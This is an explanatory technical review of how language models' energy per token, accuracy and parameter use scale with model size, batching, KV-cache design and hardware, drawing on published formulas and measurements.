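# Energy use, accuracy and parameter use of language models as they grow

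## Parameters, compute, energy and what counts as a scaling law

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or an instruction, it builds an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely next fragment based on everything that came before. The model stores what it learned from its training text in a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, such as 8 billion, 70 billion or 1 trillion. Larger models tend to answer more accurately and to use more electricity.

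Those two tendencies may not be regular. If a developer makes a model ten times larger, the energy it uses per answer might rise tenfold, fivefold or hardly at all. Its error rate might halve or barely change, and some of the new parameters might add nothing that the smaller model lacked. Energy has a unit and accuracy is a percentage, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model makes use of its added parameters. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a literature review, found no standard definition of parameter efficiency that combines a model's quality with its capacity and the compute it uses.

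### Inside a model

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" differs depending on whether it follows "river" or "savings". The feed-forward block transforms each token's list separately.

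Both blocks consist mostly of matrices, rectangular grids of parameters that multiply the list. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts four attention matrices of size d × d in a standard layer, where d is the hidden dimension, and two feed-forward matrices that widen the list and narrow it again. The widening is commonly fourfold, which gives a layer 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this sum to define the parameter count N as roughly 12 × layers × d². Many newer models add a third feed-forward matrix, which leaves attention with about a quarter of the total.

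A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.47 billion parameters. One with only 6 layers but a width of 4,288 has 1.32 billion, and Kaplan and colleagues found that its loss came within 3% of the deeper model's. Loss here means the average error in predicting unseen text, measured in nats per token. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens is e⁻², or about 14%. Because a model's shape has so little effect on its loss, a single number N can stand for its size.

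The parameter count also depends on a convention. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The omission makes little difference for a large model. But a model of 2 layers and width 128, near the small end of their range, has about 0.4 million parameters without the table, and the table for their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds 6.4 million. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 15 did not describe how the researchers counted parameters or operations, although the choice can change a study's conclusions.

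In the models described so far, which are called dense, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The largest model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Of its 235 billion total parameters, 22 billion (9%) are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. This share is higher than 8 in 128, or about 6%, because every token also uses the attention weights. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral launched in October 2026, has 1 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, as Franzen reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

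For mixture-of-experts models, "ten times larger" is ambiguous. Adding experts barely raises the computation per token, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), but every added expert takes up memory. Accuracy also depends on more than the number of active parameters. The Qwen Team report that their mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as dense models trained on the same data, while using a fifth of the active parameters.

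### Counting operations

As a rule of thumb, a dense model with N parameters performs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) to process one token. It uses each parameter about once, and each use takes two operations: multiplying a number by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum.

Training takes three times as many operations per token as the forward calculation alone, because the program must also work backwards through the layers to find out how to adjust the weights. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this operation count from the matrix algebra. At each matrix, the program computes how the error would change with each weight and with each input to the matrix. It needs the second result to continue to the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes as many operations as the forward one.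 The total is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

Running a dense model with 8 billion parameters takes 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 8 trillion, plus 16 billion for each token of the question. The Qwen Team trained their Qwen3 models, including a dense model of this size, on about 36 trillion tokens. By the second rule, training that model took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Running it would take as many operations as training it once it had processed 108 trillion tokens in use, three times its training data.

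The rules are approximate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, at 5.76 × 10²³ operations. The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10²³, about 13% less. Size alone only weakly determines training compute. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took three times as many operations as Gopher, which has 35 times as many parameters.

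Both rules are less accurate for long texts because they omit the operations attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which involve no parameters. For a typical layer shape, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of omitted to counted operations as T/(8d), where T is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, the ratio is one eighth for a text of 4,096 tokens and reaches one at about 33,000 tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, N in both rules has to be the number of active parameters, so the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs about 44 billion operations per token, fewer than a dense model with 32 billion parameters.

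### Energy and its boundaries

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a device running at one watt for an hour uses 3,600 joules, or one watt-hour. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work, has a design power of about 700 watts, according to *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026). Running at that power for an hour uses 700 watt-hours, or about 2.5 million joules. If the processor generated 1,000 tokens per second (a round figure for illustration), each token would take 0.7 joules and a 500-token answer about 0.1 watt-hours.

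Real measurements follow the same arithmetic. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measures energy per token on a server loaded with requests until the batch size, the number of requests it processes together, stops rising. It divides the energy the GPUs use in that steady state by the number of tokens generated. The result covers only the GPUs, which is one reason energy figures are hard to compare.

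Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 and split up the energy of the median text prompt. Added up step by step, their components give a different answer at each boundary:

| Boundary | What it adds | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors or similar chips | the chips that run the model | 0.14 Wh |
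| Server | the ordinary processor and memory beside them | 0.20 Wh |
| Data centre | idle reserve machines, cooling, power conversion | 0.24 Wh |

Elsworth and colleagues also give a figure of 0.10 watt-hours for the same product, but it counts only the energy used by the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The often-quoted 2.4-fold gap between the two figures therefore reflects both a narrower boundary and busier machines. The boundary alone accounts for a factor of 1.7.

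Estimates of energy use usually account for cooling and power conversion through power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a data centre draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google reports a PUE of 1.09 for its fleet. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* cites an industry average of about 1.56, at which running the same server would take 43% more energy than in Google's data centres.

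Much of the confusion in public figures comes from differences in boundaries, meaning what each estimate counts. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy of AI tasks and found that those for a single chatbot answer differ by two orders of magnitude. Nearly all count the chips, but only one fully counts idle machines. Bahi then converted the estimates to a common boundary and kept only those for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a generic system of similar scale. Five remained, ranging from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. Their agreement gives some confidence in the order of magnitude, though three come from modelling and one is a company statement without a method. Apart from boundaries, the original spread came largely from differences in model size and method. Energy use also depends on how much the model writes. By Bahi's reference values, an answer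 from a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps, takes about 14 times the energy of a short chat answer.

### Shapes of a relation

Saying that energy or accuracy "scales" with model size means that a curve describes the relationship. Four kinds of curve recur, and they differ in how another tenfold increase in N affects energy or accuracy.

| Relation | Formula | Effect of making N ten times larger |
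|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bN | the part that depends on N grows tenfold |
| Power law | y = aNᵏ | y changes by the same factor, 10ᵏ, each time |
| Logarithmic | y = a + b log N | y changes by the same amount each time |
| S-shaped | y rises from a floor to a ceiling | little change, then a lot, then little again |

Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so neither a rising straight line nor a logarithmic curve can describe it indefinitely. Over a narrow range of sizes, though, different kinds of curve can look alike. Some relations also change form partway through the range. *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs* (2025) reports tests on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, in which the computation needed to run a language model rose about linearly with the length of the text. For models that also take images, the computation stayed flat above a certain image resolution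 and dropped sharply below it, because the software shrinks large images before processing them.

The power law is used most because its exponent k summarizes the relation in one number. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope k, which can be calculated from two points as k = log(y₂/y₁) / log(N₂/N₁). If a model of 8 billion parameters uses 1 joule per token and one of 80 billion uses 5 joules, k is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. If k were 1, the larger model would use ten times the energy. Loss changes far more slowly with size. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.076 for loss against N, so doubling the size lowers the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 16%.

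The measurement boundary can also change an exponent. Suppose one model has ten times the parameters of another, and its GPUs use 10 joules per token instead of 1, which gives an exponent of 1. If the rest of the server adds 1 joule per token in both cases, the server's total rises from 2 to 11 joules per token, and the exponent drops to 0.74. Overhead that multiplies every figure by the same factor, as PUE does, does not change the exponent.

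### Three tests

A power law can be fitted to any two points, so an exponent alone is not evidence of a scaling law. A relation between model size and energy use, or between model size and accuracy, must pass stricter tests to count as one.

Judging whether a single formula fits the data takes more than its average error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking at the residuals, the gaps between formula and data, since a pattern in them suggests that the formula has missed a change of regime or some effect of the training data. Even formulas that fit closely can disagree about how far loss can fall. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82%. Under one of them, loss can never fall below about 0.22, while under the other it can approach zero.

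One test of a scaling law is whether it predicts models left out of the fit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits each curve to some of the points and tests it on the others. This matters because curves that fit the data almost equally well can give very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two curves on synthetic data, each within 1% of the best possible fit, whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the scale of the data. On four real data sets, the estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's result differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that difference reflects poor optimisation, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best available, but better optimisation would not have removed the ambiguity in the synthetic case. Hoffmann and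 colleagues fitted their own law on models of up to 16 billion parameters, then trained one of 70 billion, Chinchilla, which beat the much larger Gopher as predicted. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far such predictions can reach, and only 13 of the 51 papers they examined involved training models above 2 billion parameters.

**Do the coefficients hold across hardware and model families?** A new chip that halves the energy use of every model halves the multiplier a but leaves the exponent k unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. For energy, the multiplier can change very quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. A formula that fits and predicts well on one type of chip and one family of models is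 still useful to whoever runs that combination, but it is weak evidence about language models in general.

The best-known scaling laws, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), concern loss and compute. Neither group fitted a formula for energy. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that training energy also depends on how busy the chips are, how much data they move to and from memory and how well they work in parallel. If every operation used the same energy, the 2N rule would make energy per token proportional to active parameters for short texts, an exponent of 1. But a chip also uses energy to fetch the weights from memory, and that energy is shared across the requests in a batch.

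## How model size sets the energy of generating text

A chip that generates text uses energy to fetch weights, do arithmetic with them, and reread a record of each request's earlier text. Two research groups published formulas for the combined energy in late 2026. Together, the formulas suggest that energy per token grows more slowly than parameter count on a busy server and about as fast on a nearly idle one.

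### One request in two phases

Suppose someone sends a 512-token question to Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the model writes a 512-token answer on one H100 GPU. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes all the question's tokens in parallel, so it can fetch each weight once and use it 512 times. In the second phase, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Every new token passes through all the layers, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again and uses each one only once.

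The speeds of arithmetic and memory reads determine what limits each phase. The H100 can perform at most 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026). It can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Work that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

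Prefill for this request takes 2 × 8 billion × 512 = 8.2 trillion operations, or 8.3 milliseconds at full speed. The weights occupy 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and reading them takes 4.8 milliseconds. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes. A decode step takes only 16 billion operations, or 0.016 milliseconds, but reading the weights still takes 4.8 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy for about a third of one percent of that time.

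Fetching a weight from memory also takes far more energy than computing with it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses figures of 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each operation on an H100 and 11.68 picojoules for each bit moved from main memory. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 picojoules, while multiplying by it and adding the result takes about 1. Prefill can use each fetched weight for every token in the question, but decode for a single user has to fetch it again for each new token.

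A chip also draws considerable power when it is lightly loaded. *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 300 watts for an H100 serving one request and 600 watts for one serving 128. Doubling the power therefore supports 128 times as many requests, though each runs more slowly. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes a similar contrast between the two phases of a request, where prefill draws high power briefly and decode draws lower power over many steps.

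### What a batch can share

Servers use less energy per token during decode by generating the next token for many requests at once, so the requests share one fetch of the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this fetch to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. With 32 requests in the batch, one pass over the weights yields 32 tokens.

Requests cannot share their KV caches, which hold each request's record of its earlier text. For every token, each layer of the model computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers. When the model generates a later token, it uses the keys to work out how relevant each earlier token is and the values to draw information from it. The server stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, but it must reread the whole cache for each new token. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache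 Architecture* (2026) calculates the cache size for Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and every key or value has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 128 kibibytes (about 0.13 megabytes), and a 4,096-token prompt takes up 512 mebibytes.

The following estimates apply the energy rates from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* to the example request and are averaged over the 512 tokens of the answer. They leave out prefill and the power the chip draws regardless of load.

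| Batch size | Reading weights | Reading the KV cache | Arithmetic | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,495 mJ | 9 mJ | 8 mJ | 1,512 mJ |
| 32 | 47 mJ | 9 mJ | 8 mJ | 64 mJ |
| 256 | 6 mJ | 9 mJ | 8 mJ | 23 mJ |

Batching reduces only the first of the three uses of energy, so its benefit levels off. *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports that larger batches can cut measured energy per token by a factor of three to five, but each user gets slower answers. When Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026) lowered the batch limit for Llama 3.2 1B from 1,024 requests to 64 in *SweetSpot*, the model's best efficiency fell from 121 tokens per joule to 49. The batch limit mattered much less for answers of 4,096 tokens, because reading the caches had become the main use of energy. Efficiency was 47 tokens per joule with a limit of 256 and 52 with a limit of 1,024.

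Singh calculates the length of text at which the chip reads as many bytes of KV cache as of weights. For Llama 3 8B, this length is 122,500 tokens at a batch size of 1, about 3,800 at 32 and 479 at 256. At a batch size of 256, it rises to 1,700 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6,100 for the 405-billion-parameter model. It rises because the weights grow fifty-fold from the 8B model to the 405B model, while the cache per token grows fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.52 megabytes.

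The cache grows slowly because of grouped-query attention. An attention block has several heads, which detect different kinds of connection between tokens. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own set of keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share one set. All three Llama 3 models have 8 sets per layer, although the number of heads rises from 32 to 128. The older Llama 2 13B uses multi-head attention and stores 0.82 megabytes per token, 2.5 times as much as Llama 3 70B.

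Caches also take up memory, which limits how many requests fit in a batch. Chen and colleagues derive the rule that doubling the length of text a server must have room for halves the number of tokens per joule, because half as many requests fit while power hardly changes. In their calculations for Llama 3.1 70B on H100s, going from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens reduces the batch from 256 requests to 16. Efficiency falls about twelvefold rather than sixteenfold, because a chip with fewer requests draws less power. They based these figures on published power data and ran no new hardware experiments.

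*Where Do the Joules Go?* tested Qwen 3 32B on a B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and its measurements separate the effect of longer text from that of the smaller batches it requires. In ordinary conversation, up to 512 requests fitted in a batch, and each token took 0.151 joules. In problem solving, where answers were eleven times as long, only 128 fitted, and each token took 0.312 joules. Conversation in batches of 128 took 0.209 joules per token, so the smaller batch accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the longer text itself for a factor of 1.5.

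### The Token-Energy Law

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, turned this account of decode into a formula in October 2026. It starts from the bytes that the chip must read for each output token:

bytes per token = W/B + K × H

W is the size of the weights in bytes and B the average number of requests that receive a token in each step. K is the size of the KV cache per token of text, and H is the average number of earlier tokens. (The full version adds one to H, because the chip also writes a cache entry for each new token.) Energy per token is then

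e = c + α × (W/B) + β × (K × H) + P × τ

Here τ is the time per output token, counted across the whole batch. Fitting the formula to measurements gives the other four quantities: a constant c, two energies per gigabyte, α and β, and a power P in watts. The last term is the energy the chip uses simply because time passes.

Niu and colleagues tested three dense models, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B, on two Nvidia platforms, the GH200 and the newer GB300. They first checked the byte count against the chip's counters. On the GH200, measured memory reads differed from the simple sum by less than 0.2% on average. They then fitted the energy formula to some combinations of batch size and text length and tested it on others. Across 374 test runs, the average energy in each condition was within 3.73% of the prediction. The largest error came from applying values fitted on one chip to a second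 chip of the same type. When they fitted and tested on the same hardware, no error exceeded 2.22%.

The formula needs both the bytes and the time. For Qwen2.5 7B on the GB300, the largest error was 2.1% with both, 35% without the time term and 29% with time alone. In one set of runs on the GH200, at a batch size of 12, lengthening the earlier text from 6,144 to 10,240 tokens nearly doubled the energy per token, from 0.323 to 0.609 joules. A further increase of the same size, to 14,336 tokens, added only 0.029 joules. The timing records suggest that the software switched to a slower mode once a sequence passed 8,192 tokens. The formula needs the time term to account for such a switch, because the byte count doesn't reflect it.

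Niu and colleagues obtained the low error by putting the measured duration of each test run into the formula, so it does not show how accurately the formula predicts energy before a run. A developer making such a prediction would also need a reliable forecast of the model's speed.

They also fitted the four values separately for each combination of model, hardware and software. The results differ little between models on the same platform. On the GH200, reading weights takes 0.117 to 0.119 joules per gigabyte for all three models, and P is 138 to 140 watts. On the GB300, P is about 200 watts. The memory rate in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* is 0.093 joules per gigabyte, which is reasonably close given that it covers only the transfer. A model's size therefore affects its energy mostly through W, K and τ. At a fixed batch size, W/B is proportional to parameter count. Models of 7 and 14 billion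 parameters span too narrow a range to show how the total grows.

### The SIMPLE law, term by term

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, published in November 2026, estimate energy from a model's design and the lengths of prompt and answer, with no timing of individual runs. Their formula for one request is

E = θ₁ × d²L × p + θ₂ × dLR × (pq + q²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃ × dL) × q

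where d is the hidden dimension, L the number of layers, p the number of prompt tokens and q the number of answer tokens. R is the number of key-value sets divided by the number of attention heads, so it is 1 for multi-head attention and 1/4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The four θ values come from measurements.

The prefill term, θ₁ × d²L × p, follows from counting weights. In each layer, two attention matrices have d² weights each, and the two that produce keys and values have Rd² each. The feed-forward block has 8d². The total is (10 + 2R)d², or 12d² when R is 1. Each prompt token uses every weight once, so prefill energy per prompt token grows with d²L. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also counted the comparisons between prompt tokens, which grow with the square of the prompt's length, but dropped them when simplifying the formula.

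The KV-cache term comes from reading the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Each token's keys and values have a width of dR in each layer, so generating a new token requires reading an amount of data proportional to dLR for every earlier token. There are p earlier tokens when the answer begins, and one more after each step. Over an answer of q tokens, the model therefore makes p × q reads of prompt tokens and about q²/2 reads of earlier answer tokens.

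The remaining term covers everything else the chip does for a new token. The full derivation includes reading the weights and doing arithmetic on them, both of which grow with d²L. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues removed terms that had little statistical weight and merged others, leaving a term that grows with dL. That choice suits models of 1 to 9 billion parameters in large batches, but the transformer's structure does not require it, and the arithmetic should matter more in much larger models.

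Dividing E by q gives the energy per output token. This includes a share of the prompt's energy, which Niu and colleagues leave out, so it is not directly comparable with the figures from their law. A longer answer spreads the prompt's energy over more tokens but also lengthens the text the model must reread for each new token. Energy per token is lowest at an answer length proportional to the square root of d × p/R. With a 512-token prompt, that is about 520 tokens for Llama 3.2 1B and 730 for Llama 3.1 8B. The total energy of the request still rises as the answer grows. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) confirms this difference between per-token and total energy with measurements on H100s.

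The measurements behind the law come from the earlier *SweetSpot* study, which covered 13 dense models of 1 to 9 billion parameters from six families, each on a single H100. Every model ran 1,000 requests at each of 49 combinations of prompt and answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, with up to 1,024 requests in a batch. With the same four θ values for all 13 models, the formula accounts for about 97% of the variation in energy per token (R² = 0.969), and its mean error is 12%.

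Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues then left out each model in turn, fitted the formula to the other twelve and predicted the energy use of the missing one. R² was 0.944 and the mean error was 13%. The test was fairly easy, because most of the models left out had another model from the same family among the twelve, and all were of similar size. By comparison, the *SweetSpot* formula has an error of about 2% when fitted separately to each model, but 69% on a model left out of the fit, because it includes nothing about the model's design.

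Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also tested a formula by Zhan and colleagues in which parameter count is the only architectural input. On the same data, its R² is 0.53 and its mean error is 41%. Most of that error seems to come from treating energy as a linear function of prompt and answer length, which omits the growing cost of the KV cache, rather than from the missing design details. When Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues removed the effect of design differences by fitting a linear formula to each model separately, the mean error was still 38%. Direct comparisons of models are better evidence that parameter count is not enough to predict energy use, and Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues base that conclusion on them. For example, Qwen2 1.5B generated more than twice as many tokens per joule as the slightly smaller OPT 1.3B, an older model from Meta.

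### From design to an exponent

The exponents below are inferred from the formula of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, who do not themselves state how energy grows with parameter count.

Counting the weights in each layer gives N = (10 + 2R) × d²L, excluding the embedding table. If R stays the same, d²L is proportional to N, so the prefill term has an exponent of 1. The decode terms scale with dL, so their exponent depends on the model's shape. Doubling both width and depth multiplies N by 8 and dL by 4, which gives an exponent of 2/3 because 8 to the power 2/3 is 4. Adding only layers would give an exponent of 1, and adding only width would give 1/2. Larger models usually have both more layers and greater width, so energy per token should grow with an exponent between 2/3 and 1, depending on how much of the work is prefill.

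Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B make a convenient test, because the second has exactly twice the width (4,096 against 2,048) and twice the layers (32 against 16), with the same R of 1/4. With the published θ values, a 512-token prompt and a 512-token answer, the law gives:

| Term | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 2.2 mJ | 17.8 mJ | 8.0 times |
| KV cache | 6.5 mJ | 26.2 mJ | 4.0 times |
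| Rest of decode | 4.8 mJ | 24.6 mJ | 5.2 times |
| Energy per output token | 13.5 mJ | 68.6 mJ | 5.1 times |

The third row grows more than fourfold because the fitted constant θ₀ is slightly negative, which lowers the small model's figure proportionally more than the large model's. For an eightfold increase in size, the implied exponent is log 5.1 / log 8, or 0.78. The exponent also depends on how parameters are counted. The smaller model has about 1.24 billion parameters when its embedding table is included, and the larger has 8.03 billion. The size ratio is then only 6.5, and the exponent rises to 0.87.

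The exponent also depends on the relative lengths of the prompt and the answer. With a 4,096-token prompt and a 64-token answer, prefill dominates and the exponent for the same two models is 0.95. With the lengths reversed, it is 0.70. The proportional increase in energy from using a larger model should therefore be greater for summarising a long document than for writing a long text from a short instruction.

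This assumes that R stays constant, but in many model families it does not. The Llama 3 models keep 8 sets of keys and values per layer at every size from 8 to 405 billion parameters, so R falls as they widen. Their cache per token therefore grows only with the number of layers. By Singh's figures, it scales as the parameter count to the power 0.35 over that range.

Design can also matter far more than size. OPT 1.3B has the same width as Llama 3.2 1B and nominally 30% more parameters, but for the same 512-token prompt and answer, the law gives 51 millijoules per token, almost four times as much. The KV cache accounts for nearly all of the difference, at 39 millijoules against 6.5. OPT has 24 layers instead of 16, which makes its cache one and a half times as large, and it uses multi-head attention, which makes it another four times as large. With an R of 1/4, OPT would need about 21 millijoules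 per token. Llama 3.2 1B also used less energy in the measurements. Averaged over all 49 combinations of length, it generated 55.9 tokens per joule and OPT 1.3B generated 20.7, a factor of 2.7. A power law drawn through the two predictions would have an exponent of about 5, which is not a useful estimate of the effect of size.

### When the exponent returns to 1

The lower exponents depend on large batches. At a batch size of 1, reading the weights made up 99% of the energy in the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, and the energy for reading them is proportional to parameter count. The exponent should therefore be close to 1 for models on a personal computer or on a server with few users. Efficiency depended heavily on load in the *SweetSpot* measurements, where Falcon-RW 7B generated up to 18.8 tokens per joule with 1,000 requests to process, but no more than 2.3 with ten.

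Limited memory can have the same effect on a busy server. Singh calculates that after loading its weights at 16-bit precision, a B200 has room for the caches of 1.34 million tokens with Llama 3 8B, but only 159,000 with Llama 3 70B. If every request holds 8,192 tokens, the chip can fit 163 requests with the small model and 19 with the large one. It then reads about 1.2 gigabytes per output token for the small model and 10 for the large one, which implies an exponent of 0.99 for memory traffic. If both models ran with 19 requests, the exponent would be 0.76. Comparisons at equal batch sizes therefore make large models look more efficient than they are in practice, because they often cannot run in batches as large as small models can.

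Neither law has been tested on the largest models, which probably account for most of the world's AI energy use. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues tested dense models of at most 9 billion parameters on one type of processor with one serving program, and their θ values are specific to that combination. Their formula also does not include batch size. A model too large for one chip needs additional energy for communication between chips, and the only split model Niu and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters and ran on two chips.

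Mixture-of-experts models pose another problem for both formulas. Different tokens go to different experts, so a larger batch makes the chip read more of the weights. Niu and colleagues warn that one cannot simply replace W with the size of the active parameters and divide by the batch size. How much requests share weight reads depends on which experts their tokens need, so two batches of equal size can read different amounts of the weights.

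## Measured energy across models and hardware

The formulas in the previous section imply that energy per token grows with parameter count raised to a power between about 2/3 and 1 on a busy server, and close to 1 on a nearly idle one. Most measurements give exponents between about 0.5 and 1. They also show that a model's design and the hardware it runs on can matter as much as its size. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below count only GPU energy.

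### The largest set of measurements

Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, made more than 32,500 measurements on 21 hardware configurations, from one small Nvidia T4 to 32 A100s. They started with 55 published models of 125 million to 678 billion parameters, then changed the layers or width of some to obtain 155 architectures. They ran every model with vLLM, a widely used serving program that fills batches automatically. Within each main test, all prompts were the same length, as were all answers, so they could calculate the energy per prompt by dividing the total energy by the number of prompts.

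For prompts and answers of 500 tokens each, a linear fit to parameter count accounts for 49% of the variation in energy, and some models of equal size differ almost tenfold. Caravaca and colleagues did not fit a power law, but they list the energy use of many models, each on the most efficient hardware they found for it. The list includes 21 dense models of 2.6 to 33 billion parameters that ran in batches on a single H100. A power law fitted to these 21 has an exponent of 0.84 and accounts for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of energy. The same exponent applies to energy per token if every model handled the same lengths of text.

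Of the eleven models with more than 10 billion parameters, the four that use multi-head attention (OPT 13B, GPT-NeoX 20B, Qwen1.5 14B and a descendant of Llama 2 13B) used 32% to 45% more energy than this line predicts. The other seven share keys and values between heads, and they lie on the line or up to 17% below it. When the models process a single prompt at a time, there is little KV cache to read, and the four no longer stand out. Caravaca and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing the number of key-value sets in Gemma 7B, which used the most energy with multi-head attention and the least when all heads shared one set.

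For the 18 of these models that also have a single-prompt figure, the slope is 0.78, whereas memory traffic alone would give about 1. The small models lower the slope, which is only 0.56 between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.95 between Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 32B. A small model finishes its reads and arithmetic quickly, so fixed delays and the chip's constant power draw account for a larger share of its energy. This would be consistent with the constant and time terms in the law of Niu and colleagues.

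Energy use also depends on where a developer adds parameters. When Caravaca and colleagues increased the number of layers in Gemma 7B from 28 to as many as 84, energy use rose linearly. Width had much less effect among narrow versions of the model. One with 2.8 billion parameters used almost the same energy as an even narrower one with 1.1 billion.

To predict the energy use of unseen language models, the researchers trained several statistical models on the architecture, hardware and workload. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its average error was 10.5% on Qwen2.5 14B, which was left out of the training data, compared with 159% for an ordinary linear formula with the same kinds of inputs. This was a small test because it covered only one model, and the training data included similar models, such as other sizes of Qwen2.5. The most influential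 inputs included the number of GPUs, their memory bandwidth, the size of the KV cache and the numbers of tokens.

### Growth within a family

Comparing models of different sizes from one family removes much of the variation in design. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power every tenth of a second while six dense Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, answered requests on A100, H100 and H200 chips. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256 cut energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72, depending on the model and chip. Load can therefore change energy per token about as much as a fiftyfold difference in model size.

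In a separate test with 32 requests at a time and 512-token answers, Qwen3 8B used 0.14 joules per token and Qwen3 32B used 0.52, averaged over the chips. Energy per token therefore grew as the parameter count to the power 0.95. The larger model used more energy because it kept the chip busy for longer, taking 18.8 seconds per request instead of 5.2. Average power was similar, at 493 watts for the smaller model and 516 for the larger.

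Wang and colleagues also fitted a scaling law for inference, but it predicts power rather than energy. They tried a power law in model size and rejected it because power levels off as a chip approaches its limit. An S-shaped curve halved the error on models left out of the fit. Converting the predicted power into energy would require the time each request takes, which the law does not predict.

Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, tested seven sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, on two RTX 3090 consumer GPUs. They sent 100 requests at once, the number beyond which energy per request stopped falling. Energy per request grew close to linearly with parameter count from 70 million to 6.9 billion, except at 410 million, but they report no exponent. Because they measured energy per request, differences in answer length could affect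 the trend.

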